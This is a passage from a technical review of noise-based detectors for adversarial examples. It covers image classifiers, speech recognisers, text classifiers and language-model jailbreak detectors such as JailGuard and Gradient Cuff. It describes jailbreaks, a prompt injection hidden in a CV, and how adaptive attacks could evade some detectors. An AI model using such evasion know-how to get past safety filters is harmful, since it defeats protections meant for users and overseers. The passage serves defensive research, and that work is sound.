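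Since then, AI agents have begun to automate the design of attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), the strongest group of agents broke 37% of published defences in their original code and 87% of simplified textbook versions. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised new algorithms for attacking language models, and these beat the best existing ones.

### A robust detector contains a robust classifier

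Each attack so far shows that a particular detector fails. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) asks what would follow if a detector worked.

The argument needs an exact definition. Treat the classifier and its detector as one system, which either outputs a label or rejects the input. The system is robust on an image x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

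- it accepts x itself and labels it correctly
- for every image within ε of x, it either rejects the image or gives it the correct label of x.

Robust accuracy with detection is the share of images on which this holds. Rejecting a benign image counts as an error, so a system can't score well by rejecting everything. Ordinary robust accuracy, used for classifiers without a reject option, requires the correct label on every image within the limit.

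Tramèr's theorem turns any such system into a classifier that never rejects. The new classifier first runs the detector on an image x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the new classifier outputs the system's label for it. If the detector rejects x̂, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts and outputs that image's label, or guesses if there is none.

The proof takes an image x with true label y on which the detector is robust at distance ε.

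1. The attacker changes x into x̂, moving at most ε/2.
2. The search around x̂ can't come up empty, because x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x.
3. Call the accepted image that the classifier uses x′. It may be x, or x̂ itself, or some other image. By the triangle inequality, its distance from x is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.
4. The detector is robust at distance ε, so any image that close to x which it accepts gets the label y. The classifier therefore outputs y.

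This works for every image on which the detector is robust, so the new classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the detector's robust accuracy at ε. The new classifier also loses no accuracy on clean images, because it copies the detector's label whenever the detector accepts. The proof assumes the detector always gives the same answer for the same image, but Tramèr notes it extends easily to randomised detectors.

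The idea comes from error-correcting codes. If a code can detect a certain number of errors in a message, a receiver can correct half as many by finding the nearest valid message.

This classifier is impractical because it has to search too many images. For ε = 8/255, it must search within four colour levels of x̂. Each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine settings, which gives up to 9^3072 images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A gradient search would be faster but could miss the accepted image, in which case the guarantee would no longer hold.

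The proof also depends on the triangle inequality. It covers attacks limited in L∞ or L2 distance, but not attacks that place a patch on part of the image, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't satisfy that inequality.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it also rejects any input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. Suppose an attacker moves x, whose correct label is y, by at most ε, and the resulting image x̂ is accepted. Every image within ε/2 of x̂ then has the same label as x̂, including the midpoint between x and x̂. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is robust, so its label is y. The label of x̂ is therefore also y.

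The new detector rejects every clean image that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2, so its accuracy on clean images drops to the classifier's robust accuracy.

Together, the two results mean that a reject option can at most double the perturbation limit a defence withstands, ignoring running time. Defences with mathematical guarantees show almost exactly this doubling. Tramèr compares a certified classifier with a certified detector on CIFAR-10. The classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at a limit of 4/255, and the detector had 37% at 8/255. When both limits were doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector had 32%.

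### What the published detection rates imply

The theorem lets a reader quickly check any claim about a detector by converting it into robust accuracy with detection at ε and comparing that with the best robust accuracy any known classifier achieves at ε/2. If no classifier does as well, either the detector's designers have made a breakthrough in classification or their attack was too weak.

Most papers don't report robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr estimates it by adding up the possible errors:

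robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error on clean images)

This is a cautious estimate, because one image may count twice. Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than any known at the time. The 14 include the log-odds test and the two-criterion detector.

Tramèr gives a robust accuracy of at least 66% at 8/255 for the log-odds test. This number follows from the results that Roth and colleagues published for their 7-layer network under the noise-averaged attack. Subtracting the false positive rate (2.8%), the share of attacks missed (24.5%) and the error on clean images (6.2%) from 100% leaves 66.5%. The wide ResNet's figures would give about 63%.

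For the two-criterion detector, the figure is at least 7% on ImageNet at 26/255. If the network mislabelled about 22% of clean images, this is consistent with the worst case that Hu and colleagues reported, in which the detector rejected 20% of benign images and missed 51% of attacks.

| Detector and attack | Claim with detection | Implied classifier | Best classifier in Tramèr's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
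| Log-odds test, noise-averaged attack (CIFAR-10) | 66% at 8/255 | 66% at 4/255 | 79% |
| Log-odds test, ordinary PGD (CIFAR-10) | 95% at 8/255 | 95% at 4/255 | 79% |
| Two-criterion detector, four-part loss (ImageNet) | 7% at 26/255 | 7% at 13/255 | 5% |
| Feature squeezing (ImageNet) | 67% at L2 size 1.0 | 67% at L2 size 0.5 | 54% |

The row for ordinary PGD isn't in Tramèr's paper, but applies the same formula to the wide ResNet, which missed 0.9% of PGD images, flagged 0.2% of benign ones and mislabelled 3.8%. If ordinary PGD were the strongest attack, the log-odds test would have implied a classifier 16 points better than the state of the art. The adaptive attack that Roth and colleagues ran reduced the implied performance to a believable level, and the log-odds test is one of only two detectors that passed the check.

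It passed the check, although logit matching had already proved the claim false. So the check can only raise suspicion about a claim, not confirm it. The two-criterion detector is among the 12 that failed, but only by two points against a classifier from 2019, a margin too small to count as a breakthrough. Its real robust accuracy was also close to zero.

Classifiers have improved since then. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, the best result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has been about 73.7% or higher since 2024. The robust models tested in *VanillaBench* (2026) reached between 27% and 64% at that limit, with 82% to 94% accuracy on clean images. A classifier that withstands perturbations of up to 8/255 also withstands those of up to 4/255, so the top RobustBench classifier exceeds the 66% that the log-odds test implies. It also beats the claim at the log-odds test's own limit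 of 8/255 without rejecting any images, so the detector would now be the weaker defence even if the 2019 figures had been right.

The check remains useful for newer detectors. Lapid and colleagues retrained detectors on images made with orthogonal PGD. They report that on CIFAR-10, at 16/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, the attacks succeeded between 0% and 6% of the time. The classifiers' error on clean images was 6% to 8%. By Tramèr's formula, this gives a robust accuracy with detection of about 81% to 89%, depending on the network. That implies a classifier with the same accuracy at 8/255, about 7 to 15 points above the 73.7% on RobustBench.

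Lapid and colleagues' attacks generally became less successful as the perturbation limit grew, which is another warning sign. The best possible attack can't get worse as the limit grows, because an attacker allowed to change each value by 16 levels can still change it by only four. Their attacks must therefore have missed adversarial images within the larger limits. One possible reason is the step size. They report 0.03 for PGD, almost half of the 16/255 limit, which is very coarse if they also used it for the adaptive attacks. The retrained detectors may well be better than the originals, but the published figures probably overstate the improvement.

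The weak point of the argument is that no computer could run the implied classifier. If unlimited computing time made robust classification easy, a detector could imply an excellent slow classifier without that being a sign of error. Tramèr admits that nobody knows whether it would, but gives two reasons for doubt. In one artificial problem, researchers have proved that robust classification needs more training data no matter how much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, models trained with adversarial training can already label every training image correctly under attack, so their errors on new images don't seem to come from a lack of computing power.

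The second reason isn't conclusive, because it is about training, while the implied classifier does its extra computation when it labels an image. Still, the classifier uses a detector already trained on ordinary amounts of data. It would be strange if a simple statistical test on a network's outputs provided robustness that years of work on robust training had not.

### What noise can guarantee

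Random noise gives a proof instead of a detection rate in one setting, randomised smoothing. This method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Cao and Gong's region-based classification worked similarly but had no guarantee.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and suppose p is above one half. The vote then has the same winner for every image within an L2 distance of

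R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ used earlier. R is called the certified radius.

For a flat boundary, R is the distance to the boundary, which Ford and colleagues calculated from the error rate in noise in the same way. Real boundaries curve, but a flat one is the worst case. Moving the image by a distance r makes some noisy copies more likely and others less likely, and the ratio of new to old likelihood depends only on a copy's position along the direction of the move. The winning class's probability p falls most if the class occupies exactly the positions that become relatively less likely, which form one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even then, the probability after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

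The guarantee holds against every attack, known or future, but only for small changes to the image. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 1.74, three times the radius. A change of size 0.58, spread evenly over the image, shifts each value by less than three colour levels.

A defender can try to enlarge the radius by raising p or σ. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 1.74 would require the noise to change the label in only about two of every trillion copies, which no defender can verify by sampling. If 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the defender could be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which certifies a radius of 0.95. With p = 0.99, a radius of 1.74 would require σ = 0.75, three quarters of the whole range of pixel values, and few images are recognisable under that much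 noise.

An adversarial image can be robust enough to get a certificate, so a detector that flags only images without one can miss it. In the linear example with σ = 0.25, suppose the original image is 0.5 from the boundary and the attacker moves it by 1.1.

| Image | Position | Noisy copies that keep the label | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 from the boundary, correct side | 97.7% | 0.5 |
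| Adversarial | 0.6 past the boundary | 99.2% | 0.6 |

The adversarial image has the larger certified radius, but both certificates are correct. The adversarial image's certificate guarantees that every image within 0.6 of it gets the same wrong label. The original image is 1.1 away, so the certificate doesn't cover it. If all the weights have the same magnitude, the attacker needs to change each value by only about five levels, within the usual limit of eight.

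A certificate describes how further changes to an image could affect its label. It does not show whether the label is right or whether someone changed the image before the defender received it. A benign image that the classifier mislabels can also get a certificate.

The certificate rules out a successful attack only when the certified radius is at least as large as the attacker's whole perturbation. The original image then lies inside the certified region, so it must have had the same label. The attacker may still have altered the image, but without changing its label.

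Tramèr's converse theorem doubles the distance protected by the same certificates, because it uses the certified regions around both the original image and the attacked one. Suppose a defender accepts only images with a certified radius of at least 0.58, and the original has such a radius too. If the attacked image is accepted with a wrong label, the two regions have different labels and can't overlap, so the attacker must have moved the image by at least 0.58 + 0.58 = 1.16. This is still less than the 1.74 that a standard attack at 8/255 can move it.

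## Noise tests for speech, text and language-model prompts

The image tests add small numbers to pixels and compare the scores of a fixed set of classes. They don't carry over directly to speech, text or language-model prompts. Speech recognisers output whole sentences, you can't add a small number to a word, and a language model's answer may be almost anything. Researchers have adapted the idea to all three by disturbing the system at a different point or in a different way, and they again expect attacks to be more fragile than ordinary inputs.

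### Noise on a speech recogniser's logits

An attacker can alter a recording so that people hear one sentence but a speech recogniser transcribes another, such as "open the door". In *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising* (2021), Park, Ji and Kim built a detector for such recordings and tested it on DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser that works in three stages.

1. It cuts the recording into overlapping frames of 20 to 40 milliseconds and computes the frequencies in each.
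2. A neural network gives every frame a logit for each character.
3. A decoder searches for the most probable text, using the logits of all the frames and a model of which words tend to follow one another.

The detector leaves the recording unchanged and runs the network once. It adds Gaussian noise to the logits between stages 2 and 3, then decodes them a second time.

An attack has to give the attacker's chosen characters the highest scores in frame after frame while the recording still sounds like the original, so characters that match the original sounds still score well. In 50 adversarial recordings, the top character's lead over the runner-up clustered around 4 to 6. In 50 benign recordings, it varied much more, up to about 10. Noise with standard deviation σ reverses a lead of c with probability Φ(−c / (√2 · σ)). At σ = 3, this is 12% for a lead of 5 and 0.9% for a lead of 10. Over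 200 frames, counting only one rival character per frame, that would be about 24 reversals for a lead of 5 and two for a lead of 10.

The decoder can repair a few wrong characters but not dozens. In one of the paper's examples, noise changed the benign fragment "fresh nell" to "fresh gnell" and the adversarial fragment "is advers" to "iesi hiayof vverse".

To choose σ, Park and colleagues estimated the probability that some character overtakes the top one:

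P = 1 − Π_k (1 − P_k)

where P_k is the probability that the character in k-th place does so. (The formula treats these events as independent. They aren't quite, because they all involve the same noise on the top logit.) At σ = 3, P was 40% and 45% for two sets of adversarial recordings, and 2% and 24% for two benign sets. At σ = 5, the benign figures rose to 39% and 46%. In a trial on 200 recordings, σ = 3 gave a false positive rate of 3% and missed 1% of attacks, while σ = 4 missed none but flagged 16% of benign recordings.

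The detector compares the two transcriptions by their character error rate:

(insertions + substitutions + deletions) / characters in the original transcription

"Fresh gnell" has one insertion in ten characters, an error rate of 10%. The adversarial fragment needs ten edits to nine characters, or 111%. The detector averages the rate over four noise draws and flags the recording if the average exceeds 60%. (One sentence in the paper says "below", which would reverse the test.)

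The next table compares the results with those of an earlier detector that adds artificial echoes to the recording. Park and colleagues fed some attacks to the recogniser as files and played others through a loudspeaker. For the loudspeaker attacks, they also played the benign recordings aloud.

| Attack | Delivery | Adversarial recordings | False positive rate | Detection rate | Detection rate of the echo test |
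|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech version of CW | file | 500 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Black-box search | file | 500 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| EOT over room acoustics | loudspeaker | 500 | 0.6% | 98.6% | 89.4% |
| Metamorph | loudspeaker | 16 | 0% | 94% | 56% |

The method also takes little compute. The network runs once per recording and only the decoder runs repeatedly, whereas the log-odds test runs the network once for every noise draw.

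Adding the noise after the network takes little computation, but it means the result depends only on the logits. The detector doesn't test how the network would respond to a slightly different recording, so it measures the size of the leads and not the curvature that produces the shifts in the log-odds test. A benign recording with small leads could therefore fail. The higher benign figure of 24% presumably belongs to the speech played through the loudspeaker, which was clean read speech in a small room, half a metre from the microphone. Noisier places could well produce more false alarms.

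Park and colleagues tested only DeepSpeech and left adaptive attacks to future work. They predict that such attacks would be difficult because they would take a lot of computation, but they offer no measurements.

### Removing one word at a time

Attacks on text classifiers usually replace a few words with near-synonyms until the label changes. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, detect them by removing each word in turn. If y is the label of the full text, the score of word i is the lead that y keeps without it:

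score_i = z_y(x without word i) − max_{j≠y} z_j(x without word i)

In practice the detector replaces the word with an "unknown word" marker. A negative score means the label depends on that single word. In the paper's example, an attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly" in a scathing film review, and the classifier then labelled the review positive.

| Word removed | Original review, labelled negative | Altered review, labelled positive |
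|---|---|---|
| none | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" or "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" or "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Removing either of the attacker's words restores the negative label. In the original review, removing any single word listed in the table, even "worst", leaves the label unchanged.

The detector sorts the scores, pads the list with zeros to a fixed length, and passes it to a small classifier made of 29 decision trees. Mosca and colleagues trained these trees on 3,000 IMDb film reviews, half of them adversarial. An analysis showed that the trained detector relies mostly on the first three scores, which makes sense because two or three replacements are enough to change the label of most texts.

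On new IMDb reviews, the detector caught 95.2% of attacks at a false positive rate of 10.5%. A stricter threshold raised these figures to 98.4% and 17.7%. Mosca and colleagues also changed the classifier, the dataset and the attack without retraining the detector. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, beat that of the best earlier detector in 23 of the 28 published comparisons (22 according to the paper's text). The earlier detector, which looks for rare words, caught as few as 18.5% of the texts altered by an attack that chooses replacement words to fit the context. The new detector caught 75% to 82% of the same texts.

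Those texts were short film reviews, and the detector trained on IMDb also had trouble with genuine ones. On balanced test sets, the published F1 scores and detection rates imply that it flagged roughly 36% to 48% of genuine short reviews. One or two words often decide the label of a short review, so a genuine review looks like an attacked one.

The test removes words systematically rather than at random, so the same text always gets the same scores and an attacker would have no random draws to average over. It also needs one run of the classifier per word, which takes a lot of computation for long documents. Mosca and colleagues, too, left adaptive attacks to future work.

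Altered texts can also be used to correct a label. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) have a language model reword a social media post several times without changing its meaning, and average the classifier's predictions over all the versions. This resembles Cao and Gong's vote over noisy images. The method assumes that the classifier is right about most rewordings, so one misleading version has little influence.

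### Comparing answers to altered prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a harmful request it was trained to refuse. Attackers often find jailbreaks by trying many versions of a prompt until one works, which suggests that a small change to that version might make it fail.

To check whether a prompt is adversarial, *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes eight altered copies of it, for instance by inserting punctuation or filler strings, or by translating the text into another language and back. The model answers all eight copies, and the detector measures how much the answers differ.

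1. Turn each answer into a vector by averaging the vectors of its words.
2. Compute the similarity S_ij of every pair of answers, which is 1 for identical vectors.
3. Divide each answer's similarities by their total, so that they sum to 1: Q_i(k) = S_ik / Σ_j S_ij.
4. Compare every two answers i and j by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D_ij = Σ_k Q_i(k) · log( Q_i(k) / Q_j(k) ).
5. Flag the prompt if any D_ij reaches 0.02, or if all eight answers are refusals.

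A single odd answer is enough to flag a prompt. If seven answers are identical and the eighth has a similarity of 0.5 to each of them, the largest divergence is 0.13, far above the threshold. With a similarity of 0.9, it would be 0.002. The threshold corresponds to a similarity of about 0.75. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence inspired by randomised smoothing, instead takes a majority vote over altered copies, so it misses a jailbreak that fails in only one copy out of eight.

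Zhang and colleagues collected 6,000 benign prompts and 4,000 attack texts that had worked on GPT-3.5. Half of the attacks were jailbreaks and half were prompt injections, which divert a model from its user's task. For example, an instruction hidden in a CV might tell a screening program to recommend the applicant. The researchers also used 400 attacks and 600 benign inputs that combined text with images, which they tested on MiniGPT-4 with a threshold of 0.025.

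| Detector | Inputs | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | text | 86.1% | 13.8% |
| SmoothLLM, best version | text | 45.0% | 6.1% |
| JailGuard | text with images | 88.3% | 20.7% |

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues reported results on the whole dataset, including the 70% they had used to choose the alterations and the threshold.

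A false positive rate of 13.8% means that the detector rejects about one in seven ordinary prompts. This is partly because many prompts have no single right answer, whereas an image classifier should give the same label to a photograph and a slightly noisy copy. For example, a model asked to suggest names for a group chat may give eight quite different lists, which causes the detector to flag the request. In a smaller experiment, increasing the number of copies from two to 32 raised the detection rate from 66% to 100%, but overall accuracy peaked at between 6 and 14 copies and then declined as false alarms increased.

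### Random noise and the refusal rate

A detector can avoid this problem by ignoring the content of the answers and recording only whether the model refuses. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) takes this approach with a two-step detector. (This is a different group from the Hu and colleagues who devised the two-criterion image detector.) The paper defines the refusal loss f(x) as the share of sampled answers to the prompt x that are not refusals, and recognises refusals by stock phrases such as "I'm sorry".

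1. Sample ten answers and reject the prompt if more than half are refusals.
2. Otherwise, add random noise to the prompt, measure how the refusal loss changes, and reject the prompt if it changes too much.

The noise goes into the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text inside the model. For each of ten random Gaussian directions u_i, the detector shifts every embedding in the prompt by μ · u_i, with μ = 0.02, and samples ten more answers. It then estimates the gradient of the refusal loss as

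g = Σ_i [ f(x + μu_i) − f(x) ] / μ · u_i

and compares the length of g with a threshold. In all, the check needs up to 110 answers per prompt. The threshold comes from benign prompts alone, and limits the share that the two steps reject to 5%.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. The length of g is therefore nearly proportional to the root-mean-square change in the refusal rate over the ten directions, so the "gradient" measures the response to noise. The embeddings of both test models have 4,096 values. If the code averages over the directions instead of summing, which would fit the published numbers, the greatest possible length is about 1,012. The median for one type of jailbreak on LLaMA-2 was 1,013, so at least half of those prompts had apparently gone from no refusals to only refusals in every noisy copy. By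 the same calculation, the threshold for LLaMA-2 corresponds to a change of about 42 percentage points in the refusal rate, and the one for Vicuna to about 13.

Hu and colleagues used 100 harmful instructions, which they disguised with six kinds of jailbreak, and 100 benign prompts from a public chatbot comparison site.

| Model | Step 1 only: detection / false positives | Both steps: detection / false positives |
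|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 69.8% / 1.2% | 88.3% / 2.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 29.6% / 0.8% | 74.3% / 3.4% |

Adding noise improves detection, especially on Vicuna, the model with weaker safety training. It raised Vicuna's detection rate to 53.6%, even with a stricter threshold that left the false positive rate at 1.0%. But with only 100 benign prompts, a false positive rate of 2.2% is about two prompts, so the true rates could be quite different.

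The detection rates also include many prompts that would have failed without the detector. Hu and colleagues did not limit the test to jailbreaks that work, and they counted the model's own refusals as detections. When they had GPT-4 judge the answers, only 16% of the prompts succeeded against LLaMA-2 without any defence, and 46% against Vicuna. The detector reduced these shares to 3% and 13%. It still performed well, stopping roughly 83% and 72% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

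### Searching for noise that restores the refusal

*Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, May 2026) is the most direct test of the fragility premise for prompts. They added noise to the embedding of a single token (a word or part of a word), at strengths from −30 to +30 in steps of 0.05. For every successful jailbreak they examined, at least one strength made the model refuse, but no strength made it refuse any of the benign prompts.

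The results support the premise but count against purely random noise. Strong noise produced gibberish, as Lin and colleagues had expected. They had also expected weak noise to do nothing and moderate noise to cause refusals, but below the level that produced gibberish, the strengths that caused refusals alternated irregularly with those that changed nothing, so a single random draw can easily fail to cause a refusal.

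The detector searches for noise that makes the model refuse the prompt. It first moves the embedding towards a few tokens that often led to refusals in earlier trials, then tries random strengths. If any noise causes a refusal within a fixed number of attempts, the detector flags the prompt. This many attempts would normally produce many false alarms, but models almost never refuse an innocent request just because one embedding has changed.

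On Vicuna-13B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the detector caught 87% to 100% of jailbreaks from four attack methods, at false positive rates of 0% to 2%. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest attack in the comparison, it caught only 52% to 68%. The lower rate is hard to reconcile with the claim that suitable noise always exists, unless the search often ran out of attempts. The benign prompts came from two standard collections of everyday instructions. Innocent questions about sensitive subjects, where a model is already close to refusing, would be a harder test of the false positive rate.

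Searching seems to work better than random disturbance. The next table shows how often two attacks on Vicuna-13B succeed under different defences. RESTA is a version of SmoothLLM that adds random noise to the embeddings.

| Defence | AutoDAN-Turbo | I-FSJ, an attack that uses worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 95% |
| SmoothLLM | 52% | 55% |
| RESTA | 44% | 35% |
| Searched noise | 26% | 0% |

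The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search, because SmoothLLM and RESTA combine the answers to several copies, while the new detector reacts to a single refusal.

The method needs access to the embeddings, which companies don't give to outsiders. For closed models, Lin and colleagues ran the search on an open model, translated the disturbed embeddings back into words, and submitted the changed prompts. This caught 56% to 71% of jailbreaks on GPT-4.1 and 76% to 83% on Gemini 2.5, depending on the attack. These rates required many changed prompts per input. With only one, the rates were between 18% and 33%. Lin and colleagues give no false positive rate for this version, and trying more prompts creates more chances of a false alarm.

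### How they compare with other prompt detectors

Many current detectors run a trained classifier on the prompt or the answer. Lin and colleagues compared their searched noise with two of these detectors on AutoDAN-Turbo, and it offered a better balance between detection and false positives than either. Llama Guard 3 caught 18% to 49% of the jailbreaks at false positive rates of up to 4%. GuardReasoner, which reasons about the prompt before classifying it, caught 65% to 76% but flagged 24% to 38% of benign prompts.

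JailGuard, another noise test, has a false positive rate of 13.8%. This is far higher than the rates *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports for Llama Guard 4 (0.1%), PromptGuard (0.6%) and OpenAI's moderation tool (2.2%). However, the rates were measured on different benign prompts, and a low false positive rate means little without the matching detection rate.

Another disadvantage is the time and money needed to generate several answers per prompt. In *SoK*, a review of jailbreak defences, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) warn that this can cause noticeable delays. JailGuard can generate its eight answers in parallel, and Zhang and colleagues estimate the price at about one US cent per prompt. Gradient Cuff may need 110 answers per prompt.

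Researchers still use Gradient Cuff as a baseline, but not always with its original thresholds. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sets the threshold at 100 for all models, whereas Hu and colleagues calibrated it on benign prompts and got 131 for Vicuna and 429 for LLaMA-2. The lower threshold would catch more jailbreaks but also reject more ordinary prompts.

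The prompt detectors usually lost little effectiveness when their own designers tested them against adaptive attacks, but in the worst case Gradient Cuff's detection rate fell from 69.4% to 35.6%.

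## Noise tests for images from 2021 to 2026

Designers of recent image tests have mostly not tried adaptive attacks on their own work, although designers of prompt detectors often did. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 describe methods that flag or correct adversarial images on the premise that they are fragile, while a fourth reports that some are more stable than benign images under small noise. This disagreement depends largely on where the attacks stopped. None of the four papers gives results against an attacker who knew about the defence.

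### A sliding mask instead of noise

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, But Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, disturb an image by covering part of it. A dark square of, for instance, 7 by 7 pixels slides across a CIFAR-10 image from the top left to the bottom right. At each of n positions i, the classifier returns a probability p_ij for every class j. The detector averages the entropy of these probabilities:

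H = (1/n) · Σ_i ( −Σ_j p_ij · log₂ p_ij )

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero if one class has all the probability and 3.32 if all ten classes are equally likely. The detector flags an image if the entropy exceeds a threshold, which is 0.1 by default. This is quite strict, since probabilities of 99% and 1% already give an entropy of 0.08.

H measures only the classifier's average uncertainty on the covered copies, although Li and colleagues describe it as a measure of how much the mask changes the classifier's confidence and label. The formula doesn't subtract the entropy of the uncovered image, so an image that the classifier was already unsure about gets a high score even if the mask changes nothing. If the classifier labeled half of the covered copies "cat" and the other half "dog", all with 100% probability, H would be zero.

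The next table shows results for a ResNet-18 with 96% accuracy. The false positive rates follow from the published precision and detection rates, which are consistent with a test set of 100 adversarial and 100 benign images per attack. The JSMA attack changes a few pixels, and APGD is a variant of PGD.

| Attack | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97% | 5% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% |
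| FGSM | 93% | 22% |
| APGD | 82% | 32% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% |
| BIM | 81% | 56% |

The detector does well against DeepFool, which stops just past the decision boundary, where the classifier is least sure. It does much worse against BIM and PGD. Li and colleagues observe that the entropies of BIM, PGD and APGD images closely resemble those of benign images, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's title.

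Even these figures are optimistic, because Li and colleagues tried several thresholds for each attack and reported the best result, but a defender has to choose one threshold without knowing the attack. With a less accurate ResNet-18 (80.8%), the detector was correct on 52% to 78% of the images, depending on the attack. Guessing would give 50%.

They also compare the detector's 76% accuracy on PGD with about 47% for adversarially trained networks, but the two numbers measure different things. The 76% is the share of images that the detector correctly identifies as benign or attacked, in a set that is half benign, while the 47% is the share of attacked images that the network labels correctly.

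An attacker who knew about the mask could run PGD on the loss averaged over all its positions. If the classifier became confident in the wrong label at every position, H would fall to nearly zero. The attacker wouldn't need a separate loss term for the detector, since the usual objective already lowers the detector's score.

### Attacking the image a second time

Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, use the fragility of adversarial examples to recover the original label. They assume that another detector has already flagged the image. Their method runs an ordinary gradient attack against the image's current label until the label changes, and returns the new one. If the first attack stopped just past the decision boundary, the nearest other class is probably the original.

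The tests covered seven untargeted attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each combination. The method recovered between 91% and 100% of the labels. It worked even when the second perturbation did not point back along the first. For LocalSearch, a black-box attack that changes a few pixels, the two directions were almost at right angles on CIFAR-10, yet the method recovered 91% of the labels.

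The test was favourable because the adversarial images lay extremely close to the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, FGSM images differed from their originals by an average L2 distance of 1.14, and a second perturbation of about 0.006 was enough to change their labels again. For CW images, the figures were 0.16 and at most 0.003.

Morimoto and colleagues also compared the method with random noise. They adapted a defence for text, so that it added noise of a fixed L2 length to 25 copies of an image and took a vote. These are the shares of labels recovered on CIFAR-10:

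| Attack | Second attack (FGSM) | Vote, noise 0.1 | Vote, noise 1.0 | Vote, noise 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99% | 8% | 57% | 14% |
| BIM | 100% | 79% | 80% | 15% |
| CW | 100% | 79% | 82% | 15% |
| LocalSearch | 91% | 2% | 17% | 4% |

A noise length of 1.0 changes each value by about 4.6 levels out of 255. The vote worked well on BIM and CW images at this length. This surprised Morimoto and colleagues, because noise should restore the label only about half the time near a flat boundary. They concluded that the boundary curves around the adversarial image. This supports a similar finding by Cao and Gong, also for images very close to the boundary.

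Targeted attacks were harder to undo. The method recovered 99.7% of CIFAR-10 labels when CW targeted the class the classifier had ranked second, and 87.7% when it targeted the class ranked fifth. With FGSM, the rate fell from 95.7% to 12.2%. Those FGSM images were badly distorted, with an average L2 change of 9.2, more than five times what the usual 8/255 limit allows, but they show how the method fails. If a third class lies between the wrong class and the original one, the second attack reaches the third class first. An attacker who knew about the method could look for images where this happens.

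The method also depends on the detector that runs before it. Morimoto and colleagues used A²D, which attacks each image and flags those whose label changes too easily. Hu and colleagues measure nearly the same thing with their step count, but their detector rejects images whose label is too hard to change. An adversarial image at the same distance from the decision boundary as a typical benign one would pass both detectors.

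On CIFAR-10, one version of A²D caught 99.6% of CW images and 81.2% of FGSM images, but also flagged 13.4% of benign ones. False alarms are especially harmful in this combination because the second attack continues until the label changes, so it turns a correct label into a wrong one.

### A Gaussian-noise test for medical images

One of the simplest noise tests is meant for medical scans. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, want to catch attacks that make a diseased scan look healthy to the classifier, or the reverse. Their classifiers have only these two classes and a single output p, the probability of one class. It comes from a logit z through the sigmoid function:

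p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

With two classes, z is the log-odds of one class against the other. The detector works as follows.

1. Compute the output p for the image.
2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, about eight levels out of 255, and compute the output again.
3. Repeat step 2 with fresh noise until there are eight results, and take the median, so that one unusual draw can't decide the outcome.
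4. Subtract the original output from the median.
5. Flag the image if the output has moved towards the other class by more than θ = 2 · std(t), where t is the set of such differences for clean images.

If the differences were normally distributed with a mean of zero, about 2.3% would exceed two standard deviations in a given direction. The test requires nine runs of the network, and setting θ requires no adversarial images. When there are only two classes, the test can also correct the label by switching to the other class.

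The procedure closely resembles the log-odds test but uses probabilities instead. Like the quantile detector of Huang and colleagues, it therefore misses shifts at high confidence. The numbers in the next table are invented. All three scans show a disease, p is the probability of disease, and θ is 0.10.

| Scan | Log-odds without noise | p without noise | Log-odds with noise | p with noise | Change in p | Flagged |
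|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3.0 | 0.953 | 2.7 | 0.937 | 0.016 | no |
| Attack stops early | −0.2 | 0.450 | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.431 | yes |
| Attack continues | −9.2 | 0.0001 | −4.2 | 0.015 | 0.015 | no |

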